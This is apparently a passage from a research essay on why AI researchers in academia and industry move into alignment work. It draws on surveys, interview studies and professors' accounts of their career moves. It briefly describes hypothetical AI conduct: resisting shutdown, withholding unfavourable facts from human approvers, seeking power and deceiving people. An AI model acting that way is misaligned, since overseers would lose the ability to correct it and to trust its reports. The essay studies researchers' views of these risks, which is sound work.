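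A far larger survey from University College London, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), analysed answers from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online. About 77 percent worked in universities or research organisations, and 23 percent in industry or the public sector. The paper is from March 2026, but people answered in June and July 2024, so even the newest of these surveys describes opinions more than two years old.

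Respondents answered an open question about what worried them most about AI. Malicious use came first, at 11 percent, followed by misuse at 10 percent and misinformation at 9 percent. Only 4 percent named alignment and control, and 3 percent existential risk. Some answers may have counted toward both alignment and existential risk, since O'Donovan and colleagues could give a response up to three labels. The alignment category is also broad. One answer in it was about people using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it was aligned with human interests, which could be a worry about ordinary reliability.

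O'Donovan and colleagues expected academic and industry researchers to have different worries because universities and companies have different incentives. Tech Brew (2025) reported a difference over whether AI companies should be free to train their models on anything publicly available. Among people working in the AI industry, 25 percent were in favour, compared with 20 percent of the UK public. Academics were closer to the public, and even more likely to say that companies should need explicit permission from creators. Company employees benefit directly from cheap training data, so this gap is easy to understand. It doesn't follow that they are less worried about losing control of AI, where their interests are less clear.

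*Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, adds that researchers are concerned about who sets research agendas for AI. This concern resembles the value that scientists in both sectors place on independence but isn't necessarily the same, since someone can object to a few companies steering the whole field and still be happy with their own manager's choice of projects.

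### Why worry is not a motive for moving

Surveys usually ask for the overall probability of a catastrophe, whereas p in the model of the decision to move is the probability of a catastrophe unless more people work on alignment. A researcher who thinks humanity is doomed whatever anyone does would give a very high figure but have no reason to move into alignment. Discussing an earlier AI Impacts survey in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, Grace (2017) pointed out that people who expect an extremely bad outcome may not support safety research, because they may think the situation is hopeless.

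More often, people probably think a problem is important but should be worked on later, or by somebody else. The 2022 AI Impacts survey provides good evidence of this. Respondents read a summary by the computer scientist Stuart Russell of the argument that a capable AI might pursue a badly specified goal, and might try to stay switched on and gain resources to achieve it. This is close to the alignment problem. About 58 percent called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 27 percent thought it more valuable to work on today than other AI problems, and 40 percent thought it less valuable.

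If the same people answered both questions, more than half of those who considered the problem very important did not think working on it was a better use of time than other AI research. About 57 percent thought it was harder than other problems, which may be one reason. For example, an assistant professor without tenure might fully agree with Russell's argument and still choose an easier problem.

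Field's respondents had similarly mixed views. While 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve some concern, but people who hold both seem unlikely to give up unvested shares because of that concern.

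How worried researchers appear to be also depends on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, reports that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues found that only 3 percent of their respondents were most worried about existential risk. Both results could be true of the same people, because a researcher may give extinction a 10 percent chance but worry more about misinformation, which they think is already happening.

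Each group has criticised the other's method. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. AI Impacts objects that the London survey had a response rate of only 4 percent, compared with 15 percent for its own in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people they analysed are about 4.3 percent of those invited, which supports AI Impacts' figure. For predicting who will change topic, though, a person's biggest worry is probably more useful than a probability estimate, because people rarely change their careers over their third or fourth concern.

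### Why averages say little about movers

Most machine learning researchers never move into alignment. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 10.3 percent called it a particular interest. AI Impacts uses that figure as a rough upper limit on the share of its respondents who belonged to the AI safety community. Researchers who later move into alignment are likely to come disproportionately from this kind of minority, so a survey's average answer mostly reflects the views of other researchers.

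A survey that reported only average or median estimates of AI risk could miss a small group of researchers worried enough to move into alignment. Suppose everyone in one group of 1,000 researchers puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent, while in a second group of the same size, 950 people say 2 percent and 50 say 60 percent. The averages are almost identical, at 5 and 4.9 percent, and the median is higher in the first group. But if people need to be very worried before they will accept the drawbacks of moving, all the movers will come from the second.

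Researchers who move between universities and companies also change the makeup of the groups that surveys compare. Suppose universities and companies each have 1,000 researchers with the uneven mix of opinions just described, so that both groups average 4.9 percent. Then 25 of the very worried academics join company alignment teams. The university average falls to about 3.5 percent and the company average rises to about 6.2 percent. Industry now looks nearly twice as worried as academia, although nobody has changed their mind. Anyone who ran a survey afterwards could mistake the gap for an effect of working at a company. Such moves could also explain the 2022 finding that industry researchers were more concerned about control.

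The remedy is to question people before they move, as Roach and Sauermann did with PhD students. AI Impacts may already have some of the data. In 2022 it tried to contact everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or the one by Zhang and colleagues, to compare the same people's answers over time. It could look up which of them have since taken up alignment research and compare their earlier answers with those of the people who haven't. The sample would be small, however. Grace's 2017 chart covers 355 researchers, and if 3 percent of them had moved, there would be about eleven people to divide between universities and companies.

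## Interviews with researchers who had not yet moved

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers about alignment, which hardly any of them worked on, and five to six months later asked most of them whether anything had changed. According to *Interviews*, the project's web page, 92 of them came from a random selection of 2021 submissions to two large machine learning conferences, and five came by recommendation. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which covers 11 of the conversations, reports that Gates emailed people cold and paid participants. Because people chose whether to reply, the 92 are not a fully random sample.

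Of the 97 researchers interviewed, 66 worked in academia, 21 in industry, 7 in both and 3 in research institutes. Thirty-eight were PhD students and only 15 were professors of any rank. Many of the academics were students with advisers, so a difference between the sectors could be a difference between students and employees. Of the 28 people with a company post, 15 worked for a company with more than 50,000 staff. Someone at a company that large may not work with its most capable models, so these interviews are a poor test of the exposure explanation.

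### What each sector thought

Gates put two arguments to the interviewees. The alignment argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, orders that are hard to express in a form a machine can optimise. The shutdown argument was that such a system would have a reason to stop people from switching it off or limiting it. If the AI chief executive needed human approval for a plan, it might leave unfavourable facts out of its memo.

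About 44 percent of academics accepted both arguments. The industry figure was slightly lower, but the error bars overlapped a lot, and Gates concluded that the sectors did not differ in sympathy for the arguments. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, by contrast, industry researchers had seemed more worried than academics. The scoring was generous, since anyone who called an argument valid at any point counted as accepting it. Industry researchers tended to expect human-level AI a little sooner, but the effect was too weak to support the common claim that researchers in companies expect it soon and those in universities don't.

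Academics were somewhat more interested in doing alignment research. Only 55 people had any answer on this, and 13 of them were potentially interested. Three already did such research, all of them academics. Another 35 said no, and the last four gave answers that fitted no category. Gates's totals, combined with the published percentage for academics, imply these counts:

| | Academics, including those with two posts | Everyone else |
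|---|---|---|
| Already doing alignment research | 3 | 0 |
| Potentially interested | 10 | 3 |
| Not interested | 27 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 11 |

About 32 percent of academics and 27 percent of everyone else were either interested in alignment work or already doing it. The second group had only 11 people, so the margin of error on the difference is about 30 percentage points either way.

A comparison of people who might move should also exclude the three academics who already worked on alignment. Without them, 10 of 37 academics and 3 of 11 others were interested, which is 27 percent of each group. The gap in Gates's own chart may not disappear completely, because the chart counts people with posts in both sectors once in each, while the table counts them only as academics. But the interviews give very little reason to think that academics who hadn't yet moved were keener to do so than the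 others.

### Freedom to choose a topic

Even if the gap is real, it could exist without any difference in motive. Gates suspects that many people who were asked "Would you work on alignment?" answered the narrower question of whether their job was flexible enough for them to take on an alignment project related to their existing research. Some of them also took alignment to mean ethics, which affected their answers.

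Interviews could make academics seem keener on alignment than company researchers even if the same share of each group wants to work on it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 percent of each group wants to, but that people say they are interested only if they could actually do the work. If 80 percent of academics can choose their own topic but only 50 percent of company researchers can, then 32 percent of academics and 20 percent of company researchers will express interest.

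A weakness of this explanation is that so many of the academics were students, and a student whose adviser sets the topic may have no more choice than an engineer does. If flexibility drives the answers, professors should have sounded more willing than students. The anonymised transcripts that 83 interviewees agreed to share would allow at least a rough check.

The interested researchers' requests fit the idea fairly well. Almost all said they would need to learn more about the problem, or need a more specific research question or some incentive to work on it. Gates concluded that outreach should offer concrete problems close to researchers' current work, so that they can add a project without a "complete research upheaval". In the model of the decision to move, a ready-made question lowers the cost c and an incentive raises a, but neither changes how likely the researcher thinks a catastrophe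 is.

People who weren't interested often said the problem wasn't theirs to address, because they had other priorities, skills or positions. Some felt they were too far from the forefront of AI to be useful. Others wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems first, which is a doubt about the risk itself. Many interviewees also assumed that governments or leading AI companies were handling the problem or eventually would, which leaves little reason to move even for someone who finds both arguments convincing.

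Accepting the alignment argument didn't predict interest in alignment work. Among the 50 people with a clear answer to both questions, 32 percent of those who accepted the argument were interested or already working on alignment, as were 31 percent of those who didn't. These figures probably understate the connection, because Gates tended not to ask about interest when people had rejected the arguments or thought human-level AI would never come, to avoid annoying them. The sceptics Gates did ask were presumably those who seemed most open to the work. About two-thirds of those who didn't accept the alignment argument have no recorded answer about their interest, compared with a third of those who did.

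Gates also asked the question more often in later interviews and varied the wording. One person did most of the transcript tagging, unblinded, so a tagger who expected academics to be more open could have read openness into a vague answer.

Gates at first opened the interviews by asking how people had come to work on their topic and what motivated them. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), the machine learning researcher David Duvenaud traces his path back to finding the web page of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, with its ideas about beauty, humour and creativity. That sounds like intellectual curiosity. Answers like his from everyone would have been valuable, even though the question was about the work people already did, but Gates dropped it from the standard list and only 22 of the 97 people have an answer.

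### What people did afterwards

On July 29, 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51 percent) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 percent) said it had caused them to take a new action at work.

Of those 12 people, 7 had said during the interview that they weren't interested in alignment research, and the other 5 had no clear answer on record. Of the 13 who had been potentially interested, 11 replied to the follow-up, and none reported doing anything new.

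Among the 28 people who had said no and later replied, a quarter took some action, so we might have expected two or three of the 11 interested people to do the same. If interest had no bearing on action, there would still be about an 8 percent chance that none of the 11 would act. The result doesn't show that interested people are less likely to act, but it gives no support to the natural assumption that they are more likely to.

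The vagueness of the word "action" may explain part of the puzzle. Gates didn't define it and found it hard to tell what people meant by it. Telling a colleague about the argument might count, and that requires no research flexibility. Almost none of the twelve had heard of AI alignment before the interview, so even a small step, like reading a paper, would have been new to them.

It is also possible that the interested people meant what they said. They had asked for a specific question or an incentive, and an hour's conversation doesn't change anyone's grant or adviser. Moving was as hard for them in July as in February. Gates regards the result as evidence against the flexibility explanation, because people who were free to act should have done so. That follows only if they already had everything else they needed, and most of them had said they didn't.

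Some researchers may have answered out of politeness. After an hour with someone who cares a great deal about AI risk, a researcher may find it easier to say "maybe, if I knew more" than "no".

### Papers, careers and seniority

Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student in Tübingen, found the same pattern in much less formal conversations. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with other PhD students, counting everything from short chats at poster sessions to invited talks. It is one person's recollection, without a standard set of questions or an industry group for comparison. But Hobbhahn pays more attention than Gates does to why academics who agree with the arguments stay where they are.

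Most of the researchers Hobbhahn talked to were more open to the subject than Hobbhahn expected, and many asked how they could contribute. They rarely changed what they did, though a few people entered the field after these talks. Hobbhahn at first tried to convince people to work on AI safety, but later just explained why some people do and pointed out a few routes into it.

The main obstacle was the academic career. A PhD student has to publish to graduate and publish more to get a good postdoc, preferably in prestigious venues and with plenty of citations. The students knew that alignment wasn't an established academic field, that they might not be able to publish work on it and that other academics might not take them seriously. Often they cared most about hearing how they could combine safety work with an academic career.

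Hobbhahn found that PhD students and postdocs tended to take a paper seriously, even one that hadn't been peer reviewed, but not a blog post. Yet the field publishes much of its work online, and Transformer reports that safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon often think papers take too long. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, described their attitude as "We can't be standing around writing." The people most worried about AI may therefore publish in a form that is less likely to persuade academics.

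Many students preferred to reframe their existing topic as safety rather than change it much. Hobbhahn admits doing this too, and finds it understandable given the risks and rewards a typical PhD student faces. Where possible, Hobbhahn suggested a nearby topic that would be a real change, such as reward design for someone in reinforcement learning (training systems by reward) or interpretability for someone working on neural networks. Such relabeling makes it hard to count newcomers to alignment.

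Hobbhahn found bachelor's and master's students the most receptive, and postdocs and professors the most dismissive, although the sample included only a handful of senior people. Professors may have been more dismissive because they owed their status to their current field, because they had watched earlier AI booms collapse, or because they were less inclined to listen to a student. In a reply to a comment, Hobbhahn added that whether people took safety seriously seemed to depend strongly on whether they expected AI to transform the world soon.

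In Gates's interviews, researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, and those who accepted them had higher average h-indices, a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite it. Age made little difference, and if anything the people who rejected the arguments were a couple of years younger. These results don't fit the simple view that senior researchers dismiss the risk. Gates's sample is the better one, so Hobbhahn's professors may not have been typical. Or established researchers may be willing to call an argument valid in a paid, confidential interview but not when a student presents it at a poster session.

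Researchers outside alignment also feel this pressure to publish. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) describes researchers who want to build things that help people but put such projects aside for work that is easier to publish. One interviewee said that, without a suitable venue for a social project, the only option was to "smuggle it in" by writing a conventional methods paper and adding the project as an application.

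### Interviews since ChatGPT

Gates's interviews and Hobbhahn's essay both predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Only 41 percent of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI alignment, and some hadn't kept up with what AI systems could do at the time. Learning more about the problem was one of the main things interested people asked for, and lack of knowledge must be a smaller obstacle now.

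Arkose, a nonprofit that tried to draw experienced machine learning professionals into safety research, held one-to-one calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. The calls averaged 37 minutes and covered much of what Gates's interviewees had wanted, including research directions related to the person's expertise and jobs or funding that might suit them. Only 52 percent gave feedback. Of those, 78 percent said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, which is about 41 percent of everyone called.

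People also gave this feedback immediately after the call, before they could have done much about it. Gates's follow-up is a good reason to be careful with such answers. Arkose did offer a fairly demanding next step, a programme in which people set goals and checked in later, and 114 people signed up. It was reluctant to publish individual successes for privacy reasons, and closed for lack of funding. Its outreach emails had a 2.3 percent response rate, so the people it reached were probably much more interested than the average researcher.

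*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of the sectors, though it covers AI systems that could take over AI research rather than why researchers move into alignment. It draws on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Nine were academics, seven worked at frontier AI companies and four used to. Every interviewee at a frontier company had thought seriously about such scenarios and reported regular discussions of them at work, encouraged by company leaders. The academics often hadn't given them much thought. One PhD student said that raising the subject in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

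Interviewees disagreed about what caused this divide. A former frontier company researcher attributed it to watching progress from the inside and seeing one sceptical argument after another turn out to be false, which would be an effect of exposure. Others at the companies said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them, which would be a selection effect. Sceptics pointed out that companies answerable to investors have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. A current company researcher said that academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding, but this claim would be stronger coming from a professor.

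Comparing these results with Gates's can't show whether a gap opened between 2022 and 2025, because the samples are too different. Gates chose researchers mostly at random from conference submissions, while Field and colleagues picked some people because they had published on AI improving itself, and found ten of the 25 through referrals and professional contacts. Of the 182 researchers they invited, 157 did not take part. Their company researchers also came from the few firms building the most capable models, while most of Gates's probably did not.

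We also can't infer from a person's belief in rapid progress which kind of work they want. Someone with that belief who leaves a university for a frontier company may want to make its models safer or to help build them. The 2025 interviews do suggest that the social risk of taking an interest in these questions differs between academia and industry. If a student risks ridicule for raising a subject that a company's leaders bring up themselves, the student may lose more standing than a company researcher by moving into alignment, whatever each privately believes.

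Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics what kept them from doing research with human subjects, and interviewed 17 of them. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, but effects on their careers averaged only 0.93. The low career score is at most weak evidence against Hobbhahn's emphasis on career risk, because the sample excluded anyone whom that risk had kept out of the field, and choosing a method is less risky than choosing a field. Only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry, so the study can't show whether company researchers face the same obstacles.

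The interviews show how little freedom some academics have. One researcher had to abandon a fully planned study, at an estimated cost of $300,000, after losing a major grant. A PhD student described an adviser who only wanted to improve on benchmarks and achieve AGI. The student had given up trying to change the adviser's mind and planned to "shoehorn in" the topics that seemed important while keeping the thesis looking like an ordinary AI PhD.

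## Professors and students on why they moved

Gates and Hobbhahn mostly spoke to people who stayed in their old fields. Several professors who moved into alignment have explained why on blogs and home pages and in interviews. Unlike employment records, these accounts can show both the belief behind a move and the event that prompted it. But people often give them to persuade or recruit others, sometimes years after the decision, so statements made before a move deserve more weight than later recollections.

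### Roger Grosse: an old argument and a shorter wait

Roger Grosse, an associate professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, used to study how neural networks learn, partly to make them train faster. He told University of Toronto Magazine that he had followed discussions of AI risk for a long time and had "sort of bought into the arguments" that very powerful AI would probably end badly, but thought such AI was far away. In 2019, he said, he would still have told people that deep learning couldn't reason. When progress sped up, he turned his research towards safety.

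Grosse gave that interview in about 2024, but he had started to change direction before ChatGPT came out. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asks academics why they care about "AI existential safety", which means preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The institute's profile *Roger Grosse* seems to date from September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. In it, he wrote that he expected machines smarter than people within a few decades and that the only hope was to prepare well in advance. He already intended to work on safety as much as he could "while maintaining the quality of the research".

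Grosse's concern about quality is what we would expect from someone whose colleagues were still judging his work. The profile lists him as an assistant professor, so he probably didn't have tenure yet. He planned safety projects that built on his group's expertise in deep learning, so he could change direction without giving up his research record.

His account also helps explain why Gates found no link between accepting the alignment argument and being interested in alignment work. Grosse accepted a version of the argument for years, but acted on it only after he came to think it would matter sooner than he had expected. The model of the decision to move has no separate term for timing. But a shorter wait would raise p, because fewer people will have had time to solve the problem, and probably v, because work done now is more likely to count.

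Grosse changed topic before he took the company job. According to the University of Toronto's *What Now?*, he joined Anthropic's alignment team during a sabbatical, apparently in 2023. He now holds both that job and his university post. On his home page, he writes that he can't think of a more important problem than alignment, given how fast AI is progressing. This explains his choice of topic, but he doesn't say in any of these sources why he wanted to pursue it at a company as well as at a university.

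### Sam Bowman: worry plus a good fit

Sam Bowman studied language models at New York University (NYU). In 2022 he announced a new lab there, the NYU Alignment Research Group, and published the fullest explanation any of these professors has given for moving into alignment.

Bowman noted that AI systems had matched people on most of the tests his field took seriously in 2018 or 2019, and that they kept gaining abilities nobody had designed. He thought another decade or so at that rate could produce human-like behaviour in most language use, reasoning and planning, and companies had a financial incentive to keep going. He accepted the shutdown argument, thought a capable system might also seek power or deceive people, and doubted that anyone could reliably inspect its reasoning. He saw two options: stop the research worldwide, which would take extraordinary coordination and surveillance, or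 make sure that people build and use such systems responsibly. He preferred to try the second.

This argument would apply to any researcher who believed it. Bowman's more personal reason was that many open problems in alignment looked like the language research he already did, so he could move without retraining, which lowers c in the model. He also came across the ideas through people he knew. Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to give to effective charities, had inspired him to donate to causes unrelated to AI. Through it he got to know people in effective altruism, who talk about the long-term course of technology more than most. He insisted that these concerns are not specific to the movement. That may be right, but someone equally worried who had different friends might have taken longer to find the field.

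Bowman made a milder case in the Future of Life Institute's *Samuel Bowman*. He expected people to keep deploying AI in high-stakes settings without good evidence that it was robust, leading to potentially catastrophic accidents. He thought future systems would plausibly share components with current ones, so he saw value in finding flaws in today's systems. He didn't mention systems that seek power or deceive people. This answer is undated, but it lists him as an assistant professor, so it is probably the earlier of the two.

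If so, his worry may have deepened during his sabbatical at Anthropic, as the exposure explanation predicts. Public models could have had the same effect, though. Bowman complained that academics often judged language models by old systems, or by ones small enough to run on university computers, and said that ten minutes with OpenAI's public test page would refute some of their claims. On that view, using a current model convinces people, and a professor could do that in 2022 without working at a company.

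Bowman moved from NYU to Anthropic gradually. He founded the NYU group while on sabbatical at Anthropic, then took what he calls an extended research leave from 2022 through at least 2025, spending most of his time leading a research group at the company. According to the Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman*, he led the NYU group until 2024 and is still officially an associate professor. He had described the group as a signal of commitment to this research, so his short time leading it suggests that something about the company job was better, but he doesn't say what in any of these statements. He came closest in advice to job seekers, where he wrote that some companies that hire safety researchers may also be doing some of the most dangerous work, but that if they are hiring for safety, it is worth making sure they succeed.

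### Two theorists at OpenAI

Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also works on alignment at OpenAI, doesn't seem to have published his reasons for joining the company. His home page lists the job but not why he took it. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak (2025) argues that AI safety "will not be solved on its own". That would be a good reason to work on it, but he offers it as an opinion about the field, so calling it his motive would be a guess.

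Barak's list of posts includes a May 2022 essay called *Why I am not a longtermist*. This is some evidence that he didn't come to alignment through effective altruism, since many people in that movement are longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a central moral priority. He had also left a tenured post for a company before, for reasons unrelated to alignment, when he went from Princeton to Microsoft as a researcher. He later moved to Harvard. His taking another company job is therefore only weak evidence that he was alarmed about AI risk.

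Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, announced in *OpenAI!* in 2022 that he was taking a year's leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He was prompted by the company's language model GPT-3 and image generator DALL-E 2, which had "recalibrated" his idea of what the world would look like for the rest of our lives. His task was to ask what computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires, could contribute to making an AI do what people want. He cheerfully admitted that he didn't know. His account reads at least as much like interest in an unsolved problem as like fear, and he probably felt both.

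Aaronson came from theoretical computer science, which is close to machine learning but separate from it. Barak also came from theory, but had spent some years working on the foundations of machine learning. Both examples show that a professor can be attracted to alignment partly because it offers a new use for skills they already have.

### David Krueger: the same worry, the opposite choice

David Krueger writes in the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* that he went into AI because he was worried about advanced systems and the risk of human extinction, so he is not a mover in the sense used here. He could have acted on that worry in either sector, so it alone can't explain why he picked a university.

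After receiving a tenure-track post at Cambridge, Krueger gave three main reasons for choosing academia over industry in *AI x-risk reduction* (2021; "x-risk" is short for existential risk). The most altruistic was training people. He guessed that a professor could produce about ten new researchers in five years and someone in industry about three, and he expected the difference to compound.

How much mentoring compounds depends on where the students go. If each new researcher goes on to train others at the same rate, a professor's ten become 120 after ten years, while the industry researcher's three become 15. But most new AI PhDs take industry jobs. If all of the professor's first ten students do so, and each trains three people over the next five years, the professor's total is 50, still more than three times the industry figure, if Krueger's guesses are right. A commenter doubted the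 premise, arguing that good research attracts more people to a field than direct mentoring does, since ordinary PhD programmes can provide mentoring.

Krueger's next reason was personal. He doesn't much like coding, prefers big ideas, enjoys managing and giving talks, and doesn't like the idea of having a boss. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, he has a high z, meaning a company would have to pay him a lot to let a manager choose his problems. When a commenter pointed out that even an altruist might want an industry salary to give more away, Krueger replied that salary was basically not a factor for him.

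Finally, Krueger wanted to speak freely. He expected technical research to be important but probably not decisive, and thought that radical changes in how society governs AI were probably necessary. He also thought that companies were unlikely to support measures that threatened their core business, and that many academics regarded tech employees as sell-outs. A professorship has more status and, with tenure, more security. His reasons complicate the idea that worried researchers go wherever the most advanced systems are. That idea fits researchers who think the main problem is technical, but those who think the companies are part of the problem have a reason to stay out.

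Krueger's main consideration was how far away human-level AI was. He thought a university was clearly better if it was more than five or ten years away. If it was closer than that, he was pessimistic about success in either sector. He also agreed with a commenter that a company researcher would have more influence if their project turned out to be the one that built transformative AI, though it is hard to know that in advance. He would have reconsidered taking a university job if the institution fell below a cutoff somewhere between the top 50 and the top 100 in the world.

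Another commenter objected that almost all high-impact language research in the previous three years had come from industry, so a safety-minded professor in that area might have an effect only through students who left for companies. Krueger suggested working with companies or lobbying for government money, and said he had more faith than most people in small, simplified experiments. He has stayed in academia since. CIFAR's *David Krueger* lists him as an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, where he works on reducing the risk of extinction from AI.

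### When the question is about risk

Grosse, Bowman and Krueger all answered the same question from the Future of Life Institute, and all three cited the danger from more capable systems. Grosse and Krueger also wrote about a need to prepare or a lack of preparation. Only Bowman pointed to the connection between present and future systems, and only Krueger called the work an ethical priority. None of them mentioned interesting problems, pay, colleagues or a career.

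Three answers are far too few to show how common any reason is among academics, and the question would bias even a large sample. Asking "Why do you care about AI Existential Safety?" presupposes that the person cares about existential safety in particular. Someone who took up alignment because the mathematics was fun would have little reason to say so there, and someone who had never worried about extinction would probably not appear on the site. The answers also help attract students. Bowman used his to say that he was open to co-advising students interested in these risks.

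The same people gave other reasons elsewhere. Krueger wrote about not wanting a boss, and Bowman about how well the problems suited his skills. Their concern about risk can still be sincere, but people with several motives report the one they are asked about, so a count based on this question would overstate how often risk is the only motive.

Krueger's account of the wider field is different. He was surprised by how few AI researchers came to alignment out of pure intellectual curiosity, given how many unsolved foundational problems it has. He says interest surged from 2020 because large language models had abilities that were hard to use reliably, which made alignment methods practically and commercially valuable. Most of the researchers who arrived then weren't seriously engaged with the risk of extinction. But in 2021 and especially 2022, professors who had been in AI at least as long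 as he had began asking him what they should do about that risk, which they now took seriously.

This is one person's memory, and Krueger has campaigned for years to get researchers to take extinction seriously, so professors who feared it were more likely to seek him out. But he has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many moved into alignment for practical reasons. If he is right, many academics had a motive that hardly appears in the public statements.

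### Jacob Tsimerman, a comparison from mathematics

Jacob Tsimerman, who moved from Toronto to OpenAI in 2026, is a number theorist, not a machine learning researcher, so he belongs to neither group. His move is still a helpful comparison because he has spoken frankly about what he enjoys and what he fears.

Jacob Tsimerman's stated motive is the risk from AI. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper on ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or nearly all of humanity. According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, he told the Toronto Star that he considered no question today more important than AI safety, and that he could work on it best from inside a machine learning lab. He also thinks mathematicians are well suited to the work. In Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he says that nobody yet has the right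 ideas for making a safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are comfortable with problems whose answers nobody knows.

But AI had also changed what he would be giving up. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), Tsimerman predicts that AI will be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He loves solving hard problems before anyone else, and he isn't sure the subject would mean enough to him if machines always got there first. In the model, rapid progress raises his p and also lowers his c, since the career he would leave is worth less to him. Even Tsimerman would find it hard to say how much each contributed. Grosse describes no similar loss, probably because faster progress made his existing subject more important.

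The date of Tsimerman's move is weak evidence of when he became worried. He had spent about two years choosing projects with the Fields Medal in mind, and 2026 was his last chance to win the prize, which is for mathematicians under 40. He learned in January that he had won and announced the OpenAI job after the public award in July. As a teenager he had retired from olympiads after a perfect score, because there was nothing left to win. Pursuing the medal seems to have delayed his move. Winning it also made the move less risky, since a Fields medallist who spends a year on something else will not struggle to find work.

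BetaKit reported that Tsimerman was leaving the university, but Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that he was taking leave. The podcast TOE also described the departure as temporary and said he was grieving over it. By September he had also become scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute in the San Francisco Bay Area, which is independent of any company. It is unclear whether he still works at OpenAI.

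### How a professor can try alignment and go back

Tenure protects professors who take up a subject their colleagues think is silly, and leave lets them return to their post if the new work goes badly. A dual appointment goes further by letting them do both jobs at once, with no return date.

| Researcher | What they kept | What they gave up or put on hold |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse | Associate professorship at Toronto | Some of his time there |
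| Bowman | Official post at NYU | Leading his NYU group; taking new students |
| Barak | Part-time professorship at Harvard | A full-time university post |
| Aaronson | Post at Texas | Two years there |
| Tsimerman | Post at Toronto | Most of his work on classical mathematics |
| Krueger | A university career | Industry's resources and influence over company decisions |

Extending the model of the decision to move to include a possible return shows how much leave matters. Say a professor thinks there is a probability q of wanting to return, and that returning would cost L. The expected cost of a failed move is then qL. As an invented example, suppose q is 40 percent, and the professor values a lost tenured post at $500,000 but could restart a research group after a leave for $20,000. The expected cost is $200,000 for resigning and $8,000 for taking leave.

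The professor in the earlier example, who put the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent and valued the move at $100,000, would take leave but wouldn't resign. A professor who put the probability at 1 percent and valued the move at $10,000 would do the same. So when a professor takes leave, we learn almost nothing about which of these probabilities they believe.

A professor's decision to stay at a company is better evidence of worry about AI than the decision to go there. Bowman could presumably have returned to NYU at several points since 2022, and the longer professors are gone, the more of their research group disappears. But a company's pay and access to its models are also reasons to stay, so even a long leave doesn't show how worried a professor is about AI.

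The timing of a move can also depend on sabbaticals. Grosse and Bowman both started at Anthropic while on sabbatical, which universities usually grant after a fixed number of years. A professor who becomes convinced that she should work on alignment just after one sabbatical may have to wait a long time for the next. Her start date then depends on the university's schedule, much as an engineer's may depend on when her shares vest.

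Being able to return to a university is valuable when things go wrong at the company. By May 2024, Aaronson's leave had been extended from one year to two, and OpenAI was breaking up his team, Superalignment, after both of its leaders had resigned. In *Openness on OpenAI*, Aaronson wrote that his leave was due to end that summer anyway, and that he would spend the remaining months doing what he could for safety. Colleagues without a university post had to join another team or find another job.

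Tsimerman's institute aims to offer mathematicians the same kind of trial. Starting in January 2027, it plans to bring up to 30 of them to the Bay Area for a semester at a time to learn the field and work with people who build advanced models. A professor can usually arrange a semester away without resigning, so the format should attract people who are curious but not yet convinced. If some of them stay in the field, the visit will have prompted their move, though it may not have been their motive.

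### Students

Students generally have no job to return to, and some have had to persuade a professor before they could start. Krueger says that around the early 2020s, students wanted to work on alignment but their professors told them it was a waste of time. He says he had that conversation about half a dozen times at every AI conference he attended. He had seen the same thing in the early days of deep learning, which students also took up sooner than their professors.

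The students who approached Krueger were presumably already keen, so we can't tell from his recollection what share of students felt this way. It is consistent, though, with Hobbhahn's impression that younger people were more receptive. There are at least two possible explanations. Students may worry more about AI, or they may have less invested in the methods it could replace. The comparison with deep learning favours the second explanation, because students were also quicker to take up deep learning, and people could find it exciting without fearing extinction.

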